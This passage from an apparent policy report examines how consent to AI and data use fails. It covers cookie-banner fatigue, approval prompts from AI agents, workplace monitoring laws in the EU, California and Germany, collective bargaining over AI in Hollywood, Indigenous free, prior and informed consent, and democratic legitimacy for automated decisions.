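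The four-month wait would help people who refuse and then return to the same sites. If someone refuses cookies on the same 53 sites every week and every site asks again each time, the wait would cut about 17 weekly rounds of banners to one. It would also lower the cost in the American calculation from $3.89 a week to about 23 cents. Someone who visits 53 new sites every week would save nothing. The rule would also reduce pressure on people who have already said no, since a site could no longer keep asking until they gave in.

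The European Parliament has to adopt its position before negotiations can begin. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts this for February 2027. The Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*), so browser signals could return to the text.

The package's legitimate-interest rule for AI would also reduce the number of consent requests, but people would have to find out about their right to object and use it themselves.

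### Approving what an AI agent does

Consent fatigue may also affect users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for them. Many agents ask for permission before steps such as deleting a file or sending a message. A user may answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon, and one careless approval could do more damage than accepting a website's cookies.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of how carefully they answer, and the 65% acceptance rate for cookies has the same problem. Suppose that 95 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless. A perfectly careful user would approve 95 requests, and so would a user who refused five at random. To tell them apart, a researcher could plant a few clearly harmful requests early and late in a session and check whether users catch fewer of the late ones. The experiment would also need a second group that receives fewer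 requests, because people tire over an afternoon regardless of how many requests they answer.

Developers can reduce the burden by letting agents take harmless steps without asking, so that users see only the requests that matter. This moves part of the decision from the user to the developer, who has to decide in advance which steps are harmless.

An employee who uses an agent at work may also be under pressure to approve its requests, because refusing one can stop a task that the employer expects by the end of the day. Tired employees and those with a deadline could both click "approve" without looking, but fewer requests would help the tired ones more.

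### When refusing costs more than a click

Participants in both cookie experiments could refuse and still use the website. If a site had insisted, they could usually have gone to another one. European regulators also reject "cookie walls", which keep out people who do not accept. So these studies can show how design and repetition affect people when refusing has few consequences, but not how people answer when they might lose their job for refusing.

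The findings about steering probably apply to workplaces too. An employer that puts "I agree" on the first screen of a staff portal and the option to refuse three screens later would probably get fewer refusals, even from staff who had nothing to fear. But removing the extra screens would not protect the call-centre worker who faces dismissal.

Workers would face the same pressure to consent if they received fewer requests. Suppose the call centre had sent a separate notice for each of ten monitoring tools and then replaced them with one form. Staff might read the form more carefully, and some might notice for the first time that the software passes their scores to managers. But if refusing still meant dismissal, most of those who objected would probably sign anyway. A single setting that refused all monitoring, like the browser signal, could make things worse by giving managers a list of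 the staff who used it.

A workplace experiment could separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of managers seeing the answers. A company could send staff at some sites ten requests over a month and staff at others one request covering the same tools. At half the sites in each group, an outside body would keep the answers from managers, as in the test of voice scoring proposed earlier. If the single request led to more refusals only where managers could not see the answers, fatigue would matter only once refusing was safe. If hiding the answers led to more refusals however many requests staff received, the company could not blame the number of forms for staff signing them.

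## Rules that hold whatever people agree to

Lawmakers can also protect people with a *mandatory limit*, a rule that applies whether or not the person affected has consented, as the minimum wage does. If the law forbids employers to score workers' moods, nobody has to refuse the scoring, so managers never learn who would have refused. The rule protects a worker who fears dismissal as much as one with three job offers, and it also protects workers who never read the notice about the scoring.

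Supporters of mandatory limits disagree about how much consent should still count. Some would keep asking people for consent but limit what they can agree to, while others would ban certain uses of AI outright.

### Murky consent and a request for bank data

Solove proposes the milder version. He thinks most consent to data use is a fiction and that attempts to make it real can backfire, because a company may feel entitled to do more with the data once someone has ticked a box. He wants the law to treat most such agreement as *murky consent*, between full consent and none, which would give an organisation only a weak licence to use the data. The organisation would owe the person four duties, even if the person had gladly clicked "I agree", and could lose the licence by breaking them.

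Solove writes about consumers, so lending is a good test. Suppose an online lender asks an applicant for access to three months of bank transactions.

The *duty to obtain consent appropriately* forbids trickery and requires stricter methods as the risk grows. Bank records can reveal illness, religion and gambling, so a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. The lender would at least need to ask separately, and perhaps also show a warning and require a pause before the applicant could confirm.

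Under the *duty to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations*, consent does not cover uses a reasonable person would not expect, even if the notice mentions them. An applicant expects the lender to look at income and regular bills, but not to use the records to train an AI model for other companies. To do that, the lender would need real consent, which Solove thinks is very hard to get, or another legal basis.

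The *duty of loyalty* requires an organisation to put the person's interests before its own, as a trustee must. A loyal lender could use bank records to offer a lower rate, but not to spot desperate applicants and charge them more. The duty is hard to apply to lending, because lenders check these records largely to protect themselves from losses and sometimes have to turn people down. A court would probably have to apply the duty to how the lender uses the records and still let it refuse the loan.

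The *duty to avoid unreasonable risk* invalidates consent if the data use creates an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society. Solove weighs risk against benefit, so reading three months of transactions may be reasonable if it gets someone a loan. Keeping a rejected applicant's records for ten years would expose the applicant to a leak and bring them no benefit. The duty could also cover the harm in He, Huang and Zhou's model, where the option to share bank data can leave even borrowers who refuse worse off. An applicant cannot consent to that harm on behalf of the other people it affects.

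The four duties would make it safer to agree, but people who refuse would be no better off than before. An applicant who wants to keep the records private might still go without the loan.

### Data that platforms may not use

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further and bans some uses of data outright. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

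- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is not offering or doing platform work;
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or going on strike;
- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, health, trade union membership or sexual orientation;
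- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

The article makes no exception for consent and applies from the start of recruitment. Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The biometric ban still allows a platform to compare a courier's selfie with a photograph the courier supplied earlier, if data protection law permits it. Manjang lost his Uber Eats account after a check that tried to match his selfies to his own account, and Article 7 would not have ruled out that check.

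Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Most of these workers in the 23 countries that missed the deadline for national laws cannot yet enforce Article 7 against a platform.

### Inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act applies in every member state without national legislation. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

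In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission reads the ban as covering job applicants as well as employees. It reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer could not use safety to justify software that looks for burnout among its staff. But the Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that judges a worker's mood from the wording of emails is not covered.

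The ban would cover part of the call-centre software. If the tone score labels a worker as irritated or bored, the employer may not use it in the EU, even if the worker agreed to it. The ban does not apply if the software measures only speed and volume, because the act does not treat noticing a raised voice as inferring an emotion. The Commission also accepts that call centres may track their customers' emotions, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. An employer could therefore drop the tone score and judge workers by how annoyed their customers sound, which might be no easier on the workers.

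### California's 2026 laws

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises four laws on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. SB 951 requires employers giving notice of certain mass layoffs to disclose the part AI played. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, unless they set another date.

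SB 947, on automated decisions, will apply from 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not use automated systems to infer characteristics such as race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. They may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision, and if that person cannot, the employer may not use the system's output. Dismissed workers must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

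The law lets employers monitor and score their staff. It also lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, so a manager might confirm a low call score without listening to any calls. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

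Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that that bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used such systems, whereas SB 947 requires notice only after a decision. Legislators also narrowed SB 947. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts covered the deactivation of workers' accounts, gave workers a copy of their last twelve months of data and let them sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

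Even so, the four laws add protection where there was very little. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls the earlier rules "the wild west" in Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026).

### Rights that begin after a decision

Other rules let deployers use an automated system but give people a way to challenge the result. Article 22 of the GDPR already gives some rights of this kind to people subject to purely automated decisions, and the Platform Work Directive adds more for platform workers. Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The directive also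 protects the platform's reviewers from dismissal for overruling the software.

American law had similar rules for credit and welfare long before modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people who need the money to live can't wait for a later one. The same reasoning applies to couriers, who may wait two weeks for a careful answer after a platform suspends them and earn nothing in the meantime.

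Review also works better against mistakes than against bad rules. If software wrongly accuses a driver of fraud, a reviewer can look at the evidence and restore the driver's account. But if an employer dismisses the slowest quarter of its staff and the software correctly places someone in that group, a reviewer has no error to correct. People also have to complain before anyone reviews the decision, and many workers are afraid to complain.

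### Moving the burden to developers and deployers

In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that the present system leaves too much to individuals. They write mainly about generative AI trained on personal data. People who agree to share their data cannot foresee everything a model will produce from it, and cannot easily withdraw it after a developer trains the model. Agreeing can also limit their later choices. People who share their financial histories, for example, help lenders build systems that may class them as risky and restrict their access to credit, housing or jobs.

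Pistilli and Trevelin would shift the burden to those who create and deploy AI. Companies would design systems that protect privacy by default and seldom need to ask for consent. Regulators would require companies to show that they comply with legal and ethical standards. People would still make some choices themselves, and Pistilli and Trevelin praise Apple for letting users decide which health data to share, with whom and for what purpose.

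The argument is strongest where people cannot know what they are agreeing to. It is weaker for a worker who understands the software and signs to keep a job. Including developers is still useful, because a vendor may sell the same product to thousands of call centres, and a rule that stops the sale protects the staff of all of them. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions works partly this way, since it covers sellers as well as employers.

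### Four ways to respond when consent fails

Levinson and Pozen find that American reformers respond to failures of consent in four main ways, whether in privacy, plea bargaining or employment. The examples in the table come from the laws and proposals described so far.

| Response | What lawmakers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define consent down | Accept poor consent as valid | Illinois's signed release as a condition of employment |
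| Strengthen the consent rules | Require clearer, better-informed or freer agreement | The GDPR's test for consent |
| Abandon consent | Replace it with duties, bans or permissions | Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive |
| Change background conditions | Reduce the inequality that makes people agree | Support that leaves workers less dependent on one employer |

Murky consent combines two of these responses. Poor consent still counts, but it comes with duties like those Levinson and Pozen list among the replacements for consent.

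Levinson and Pozen warn that reforming the consent rules alone will usually fail to protect vulnerable people, because the surrounding inequality remains. Their evidence is a survey of legal fields, so it cannot show how often such reforms fail. The warning applies more to the call-centre worker who faces dismissal than to cookie banners, where a better design lets more people refuse.

Dropping consent does not always protect people either, because an organisation may then go ahead without asking anyone, as Ireland's welfare department did with face matching. Levinson and Pozen think the case for keeping consent is weakest where it is mainly a means to another goal, such as privacy, and regularly fails to achieve it. Even there, whether dropping consent protects people also depends on what replaces it.

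Levinson and Pozen prefer to change background conditions. A call-centre worker who could live on unemployment benefit for six months would find it easier to refuse voice scoring, and any intrusive tool that lawmakers had not yet thought to ban. Lawmakers could also use competition law against employers that dominate a local labour market. Such changes cost more and take longer than a ban, and Levinson and Pozen concede that people often dismiss these proposals as utopian.

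### Enforcement and delay

A ban protects people only if the authorities enforce it. Solove makes this point about the four duties, and warns that organisations can reduce any duty to paperwork unless regulators examine their decisions closely. SB 947's standard penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that dismissed 200 people on uncorroborated scores would owe $100,000, although prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. European fines can be far larger but may come years after the conduct. The Dutch authority announced its fine against Uber in August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

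Companies may also win over their regulators, or persuade legislators to weaken a rule before it reaches a regulator. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. Rules about consent are just as vulnerable because they also need enforcement, and a ban is often easier to check. An inspector can look at software's output to see whether it produces a mood score, but would have to learn what each of 3,000 workers feared to find out whether they signed freely.

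Rules can also fall behind the technology. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. On the day of that deadline, it was still urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A company can change its software in a week. Because Article 7 lists particular kinds of data, a platform could look for an unlisted kind that would reveal much the same thing.

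Solove's duties would stay useful longer, because a court can apply the idea of an unreasonable risk to a system that did not exist when the legislature passed the law. But companies would not know in advance exactly what the law allowed. Solove sees this uncertainty as an advantage, since it should make companies handle data more carefully. It could also lead a cautious lender to stop asking for bank data, which would hurt applicants who hoped to benefit from sharing it.

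### People who want the trade

Solove himself gives the main reason not to ban everything that consent now permits, which is that doing so would be too paternalistic. Some people want to trade their data for discounts, accept location tracking for its benefits, or prefer a free website that uses their data to one that charges. A law that overrode every choice people made with poor information or under some pressure would leave them hardly any choices.

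In Nam's study, borrowers with low credit scores gained the most from sharing bank data. A ban on using bank data would take that option from them, while Solove's duties would let them keep it on safer terms.

Bans can also prohibit tools that workers want. A driver might welcome a camera that sounds an alarm when their eyes begin to close. The AI Act leaves room for this, because it treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion and makes an exception for safety. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive has no safety exception. If a court decided that detecting exhaustion means inferring someone's state of health, a delivery platform could have to switch off an alarm its drivers had asked for.

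But some bans are not paternalistic, because they protect other people, as in the Alamo Foundation case. A ban on mood scoring would also protect the colleagues of anyone willing to accept the scoring.

Review boards for research on prisoners ask whether people who can easily refuse would accept the same risks. This test also helps in choosing between a ban and a weak licence. Plenty of borrowers with other options might share bank records for a better rate, which favours regulating the practice rather than banning it. Probably few workers who could safely refuse would let an employer score their moods, so a ban would deprive few people of anything they want. The test needs evidence of what people choose when they can safely refuse, and researchers have collected little of it in workplaces.

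Legislators can also let collective agreements, rather than individual workers, lift a limit. SB 947 makes no exception for a worker who agrees to purely automated discipline. But a collective bargaining agreement can set the law aside if it does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The Platform Work Directive lets countries allow collective agreements that depart from its rules on health and consultation, but not from the bans in Article 7.

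## Consent given by a group

When a union agrees to set aside the limits in SB 947, it gives *collective consent*, meaning agreement that a group gives or refuses through a body that speaks for it. A group can often refuse where one worker cannot, because an employer can replace one person much more easily than everyone. If a call centre with 200 staff introduces voice scoring and one worker refuses, the employer can dismiss and replace that worker within weeks. If all 200 refuse together, nobody answers the phones, so the employer has to drop the software or offer something in return. A group can also vote by secret ballot, so that managers learn that the staff rejected the software but not who voted against it.

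Data about some workers also reveals things about others. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking for new legislation, points out that employers can pool workers' data and run algorithms on it, so workers need protection as a group. Marta Otto noted that software can judge one worker by standards drawn from others. If 180 staff accepted voice scoring and 20 refused, the choice of the 180 would therefore also affect the 20.

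People who act together can still be replaced. In 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and trained replacements over the following years. AI could make it easier for other employers to replace strikers. A walkout does less damage to a call centre whose software can answer most calls, even when the workers are protesting against that software.

### Works councils in Germany

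Staff at a private German business with at least five permanent employees can elect a *works council*, which represents them whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to include any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Voice scoring would clearly qualify, and so does much ordinary office software that logs what people do.

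The call-centre employer would first have to explain the software to the council. Since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an AI expert more easily, at the employer's expense. The two sides would then negotiate a works agreement, a written contract that covers the whole workforce. It might limit the software to team averages, forbid managers to use scores in dismissals, and require the employer to delete recordings after a month. If the employer switches on the software without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

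A works council may not call a strike. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they cannot agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee's decision takes the place of a works agreement, though either side can challenge it in court.

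The committee could approve voice scoring over the council's objections, so the council has no final veto. But the employer cannot impose the software alone, and a long negotiation delays its introduction. The council shares in the decision but has less power than a patient, who can refuse surgery without having to persuade a neutral chair.

The right also has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not monitor what they did there.

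### The limit on collective agreements under the GDPR

A works agreement can also set rules for personal data. Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements, which include works agreements. The rules must contain safeguards for workers' dignity and rights, with particular attention to transparency, monitoring and data transfers within a corporate group. German law allows employers to process employees' data on the basis of a collective agreement.

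German labour courts had largely allowed employers and works councils some flexibility to agree to things the GDPR would otherwise forbid, according to *European Court of Justice*, a note by the law firm CMS. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended that flexibility in *MK v K GmbH* (2024).

MK, who chairs his company's works council, sued his employer. In 2017 the company began copying staff data to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system that its parent group was introducing. Under a works agreement, it could transfer certain details to fill the new system, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers, but could not use Workday to appraise anyone during the test phase. MK claimed that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status to the parent company's server in the United States. He argued that it could have tested the software with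 dummy data.

The CJEU held that data use under a collective agreement must also satisfy the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement that the use be necessary. National courts must fully review compliance and disregard any provision that fails. The judges accepted that employers and workers' representatives usually know best what a workplace needs, but held that they may not compromise on data protection for economic or practical reasons.

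According to a case-law summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Federal Labour Court ruled in May 2025 that transferring data beyond the agreement had not been necessary, and treated MK's loss of control over his data as damage. It awarded him €200.

A works council agreement can strengthen the GDPR's protection but not weaken it. If a council accepted voice scoring in return for a pay rise, a worker could still argue in court that the employer did not need the scoring. Californian unions have more to trade under SB 947. The European rule protects workers whose representatives make a bad bargain, but it leaves those representatives with less to offer an employer.

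### Writers and actors in Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA bargain with an association of studios and streaming companies. Both unions went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers stayed out for 148 days and the actors for 118, and the studios could not replace them.

The writers' 2023 contract prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI output as a writer's work when assigning credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. The 2026 contract, which runs until 1 May 2030, keeps these rules. According to a WGA summary, it also requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot refuse the licence.

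The actors' contract mainly concerns the *digital replica*, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology such as AI. The 2026 contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which describes the deal that members later ratified.

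| Subject | Term in the 2026 contract |
|---|---|
| Replicas made from film footage, without a scan | Performers have the same protections as for scanned replicas |
| Altering a recorded performance | A studio that relies on the script to avoid asking again may use only a script the performer had by the last day of performing the scene |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | Studios need the performer's consent, for films and programmes that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
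| Replicas the studio did not create | Performers must consent and receive at least the day rate, plus payments for reuse where a live performance would earn them |
| Strikes | Studios may not use a replica if they need consent for that use and the performer could refuse to work |
| Transfer of a replica to another company | The studio stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the rules in writing |

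The strike term protects the union's power to refuse, because without it a studio could have kept filming with digital copies of the striking performers.

In most other respects, the union sets the terms and each performer decides whether to accept. However, SAG-AFTRA confirmed in answers to members' questions about the 2023 contract that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not consent to a replica. Under the new contract, a producer must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but does not have to volunteer it. Collective bargaining has therefore done more to improve the terms for performers who consent than to protect those who refuse.

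When an AI-generated performer copies nobody in particular, a studio has no individual whose consent it could seek. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the union had been expected to propose that studios pay into a fund whenever they used such a performer. People called the idea the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, and two studio sources said it was never acceptable. Advertisers had accepted a similar payment in the 2025 commercials contract. According to DLA Piper (2025), a producer that uses such a performer alongside a human lead owes 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions.

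The film studios agreed instead that they do not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract does not define that phrase. Studios must notify the union and bargain, and the union can seek damages in arbitration. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertain outcome will deter studios. Whether they do depends on how arbitrators interpret the phrase, and a studio with a large budget may be willing to test it.

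### Free, prior and informed consent

Outside the workplace, collective consent has its longest history in governments' dealings with Indigenous peoples. Britain's Royal Proclamation of 1763 cited fraud in purchases of Indigenous land in North America. It banned private purchases and required the Crown to buy only at a public assembly of the people concerned, so a settler could no longer get valid title by paying one willing individual.

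The modern standard is *free, prior and informed consent*. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids governments to relocate Indigenous peoples without it. Before approving projects that affect Indigenous peoples' lands, governments must also consult them in good faith, through institutions the peoples themselves choose, to obtain their consent. "Free" rules out coercion and manipulation, and "prior" means that governments must ask before they approve the project. Governments disagree about whether the duty to seek consent gives Indigenous peoples a veto over projects. A 1997 Philippine law goes further, defining this consent as a consensus of all members of the community, reached under their own customs.

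In 2013 India's Supreme Court let village assemblies decide whether a planned bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills would violate villagers' religious and forest rights. All twelve assemblies consulted rejected the mine, and the environment ministry then refused permission. Critics objected that the state government had picked only twelve villages out of more than a hundred in the area. The result might have been less clear if the state had picked villages that hoped for jobs.

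Indigenous groups have applied the same idea to AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of recorded speech from volunteers to build its own speech-recognition tools. It declined to give the recordings to outside technology companies because, in its view, the language belongs to the community. An individual speaker could have sold a recording of their own voice, but enough sales would have let a company build a model of everyone's language.

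Many workplace arrangements are weak on the requirement that consent be "prior". An employer that consults its staff after signing a three-year software contract would lose money if they refused, so it is likely to resist a refusal.

### Whether collective voice changes the technology

The best evidence that workers' representatives change AI systems comes from case studies. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared call centres at a German and a Norwegian telecommunications company. In both, worker representatives used co-determination rights and data protection law to limit managers' use of algorithms to monitor staff. The workers did the same kind of job as those in this report's main example, but few call-centre workers elsewhere have representatives with comparable rights.

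In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl describes how BT, the British telecommunications company, designed a system for allocating repair jobs with input from the engineers whose work it would organise. The system matched engineers to jobs more accurately and saved money, and the engineers could still influence their schedules. This is a single successful case, and it does not show what BT would have built without the engineers' input.

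In an OECD survey of more than 5,000 finance and manufacturing workers, those whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Consultation may have helped, but considerate employers probably consult more and also choose better tools.

Protest without bargaining rights can win small concessions. After Meta staff objected to software that tracked their mouse movements, the company let them request half-hour pauses in the tracking, according to headlines carried alongside TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*. No law obliged Meta to reach an agreement, so it could decide how much to concede.

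Researchers could measure the effect more directly by studying one monitoring product that many employers use. They could compare which functions are switched on in workplaces with and without a works council, and in the same workplaces before and after staff elect one. If councils make a difference, fewer intrusive functions should be switched on in workplaces that have one.

### British and European proposals

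Between July and September 2026 the British government consulted on whether to regulate workplace monitoring. Its *Make Work Pay* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity. The paper describes three options without choosing one, and leaves open the possibility of doing nothing.

The weakest option is guidance that employers may ignore. Another is a statutory code of practice. Breaking it would not itself be unlawful, but a tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25% when a worker won a related claim, such as unfair dismissal. The strongest option would require employers to consult and negotiate with a union or elected representatives before they introduce monitoring technology. Employers would have to seek agreement but would not have to reach it. Tribunals would probably order an employer that skipped this process to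 pay a financial award, but the technology could stay.

Even under the strongest option, the employer could go ahead if all staff were opposed. The duty to consult might improve the software and force the employer to explain it, but it would not produce collective consent, and an employer should not describe a completed consultation as agreement.

In a December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament said that individual consent should not be a lawful ground for automated monitoring or decision-making at work, because of the imbalance of power. This rule resembles Recital 39 of the Platform Work Directive but would cover all workers. Adams-Prassl would also exclude legitimate interests and the public interest, leaving employers to rely only on strict necessity for the contract, a legal obligation or someone's vital interests.

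The Parliament also wants a list of bans like those for platforms, and protection from retaliation for workers who use their rights. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating systems that affect pay, evaluation, tasks or hours. For this consultation, the resolution relies on a 2002 directive that requires employers to seek agreement but not to obtain it, and lets countries exempt businesses with fewer than 50 employees. Only the European Commission can propose such a law, and a resolution cannot compel it to.

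### Outvoted members and people without a union

A majority can accept terms that some members would refuse. Writers approved their 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026), and the 456 who voted against it have to work under it too. Actors approved theirs with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported, but only about 19% of members voted, so fewer than one in five members voted for the deal.

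Majority votes are easier to defend when a group needs a single answer. A workforce has to have one shift pattern, even though some workers will dislike it, but each worker can decide separately whether to have their face scanned. Most people would find it strange to lose control over their own likeness because their colleagues didn't mind giving up theirs. The actors' contract suggests a sensible division, in which the union negotiates minimum terms and each performer keeps the right to refuse a replica. Legal rights that no vote can remove are a further protection, as MK found.

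The larger problem is that most workers have no union or works council to consent for them. About 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Even in Germany, fewer than one in ten eligible private businesses have a works council, though these tend to be large and employ roughly two-fifths of the workforce. The workers Víctor Sánchez and Wilneida Negrón described, who have little power and face the most intrusive tools, are unlikely to have either. If collective consent were the only safeguard, these workers would have no protection, which is a reason to keep mandatory limits as a minimum.

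Job applicants usually have nobody to speak for them. A German employer needs its works council's consent to guidelines for selecting applicants, including guidelines drawn up with AI. But existing staff elect the council, and they may care more about their own jobs than about fair treatment for applicants.

Applicants can organise, as actors have done, because actors apply for work throughout their careers and their union represents them between jobs. Their 2026 contract bars studios from using audition recordings for anything except casting, and from publishing them without written consent. An applicant who records answers for an AI interviewer at an ordinary company has no equivalent contract. The European Parliament would require employers to tell applicants about automated systems when they apply, but would not give applicants any say over their use.

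Welfare claimants cannot strike, and an agency loses no revenue if they stay away, but they can still organise. In the Netherlands, a national council representing benefit claimants joined civil-rights groups in a lawsuit against SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, and a trade union federation supported them. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The council helped to stop the system, but it had to go to court to do so, after the government had introduced SyRI.

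Employers can also bribe a group's leaders. In the 2000s Volkswagen managers paid for luxury trips and secret bonuses for members of the company's works council, and in 2008 a court sentenced the council's former chair to prison. Bribing a leader can do more damage than frightening one worker, because the leader's agreement binds the whole group.

Groups can guard against leaders who trade away their members' interests by publishing the full terms and holding a secret vote on them, as the Hollywood unions do. The public assembly required by the Royal Proclamation served a similar purpose. These safeguards work less well when the terms are technical, because a leader could trade away a software setting that few members understand, so the group also needs its own expert.

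### Authority over people who never agreed

Most people meet AI systems as borrowers, patients or citizens, and only the public is a large enough group to speak for all of them. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask what entitles anyone to use automated systems to make decisions about other people. They call this the question of legitimacy, and argue that making fair or accurate decisions is not enough to give someone that right. A skilled investor would probably manage a reckless friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over.

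Stone and Mittelstadt consider whether individual consent could supply that right. It usually fails because people do not know about the system, could not understand it or have no alternative. A defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores, and a family may find that the nearest school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so consent fails them most often. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that it suits only low-stakes systems whose services people could reasonably do without.

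Under *public reason*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable person would reject. This may settle that everyone deserves equal basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about how many people a court may detain who would never have reoffended, in order to detain one who would. Designers of a risk-scoring system still have to choose an answer.

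Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about *democratic authorisation*, in which people have equal influence over who may hold power and within what limits. Voters don't need to understand the software. For example, legislators forbid discrimination and decide who may sell insurance without setting anyone's premium. Wealth and education give some people more influence than others, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect democracy can still confer some.

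On this view, not every use of AI needs new authority. A bank already permitted to judge loan applications can use software to do so under the same permission, unless the software changes the bank's power or gives power to someone new. The developer of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American courts, gained influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state. A vendor whose scores decide which call-centre workers keep their jobs gains similar influence, though neither the workers nor the public chose the vendor.

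Under democratic authorisation, as with works councils, a majority can approve the surveillance of a minority it distrusts. Welfare claimants are an obvious target. Legislators may also grant power so vaguely that it is unclear what they approved, as with the legislation that Ireland's welfare department cited for face matching. Approval by an elected parliament therefore works better alongside individual rights than in place of them.

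### What would count as a public refusal

The same question arises for AI more capable than the people it would affect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

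The statement reverses the usual default. Under notice and choice, a company may proceed unless people object, and many treat AI development the same way. The statement would instead require developers to stop until people approved, so silence would count as refusal. This makes sense if approval cannot be undone. The public can change its mind after refusing, but after approving it may be unable to switch off a system more capable than itself. Refusal still harms some people, such as patients who might have been cured sooner, and they may be too few to win a vote.

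The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. These answers are evidence of public caution, but the 64% includes both people who want to wait and people who want to stop for good.

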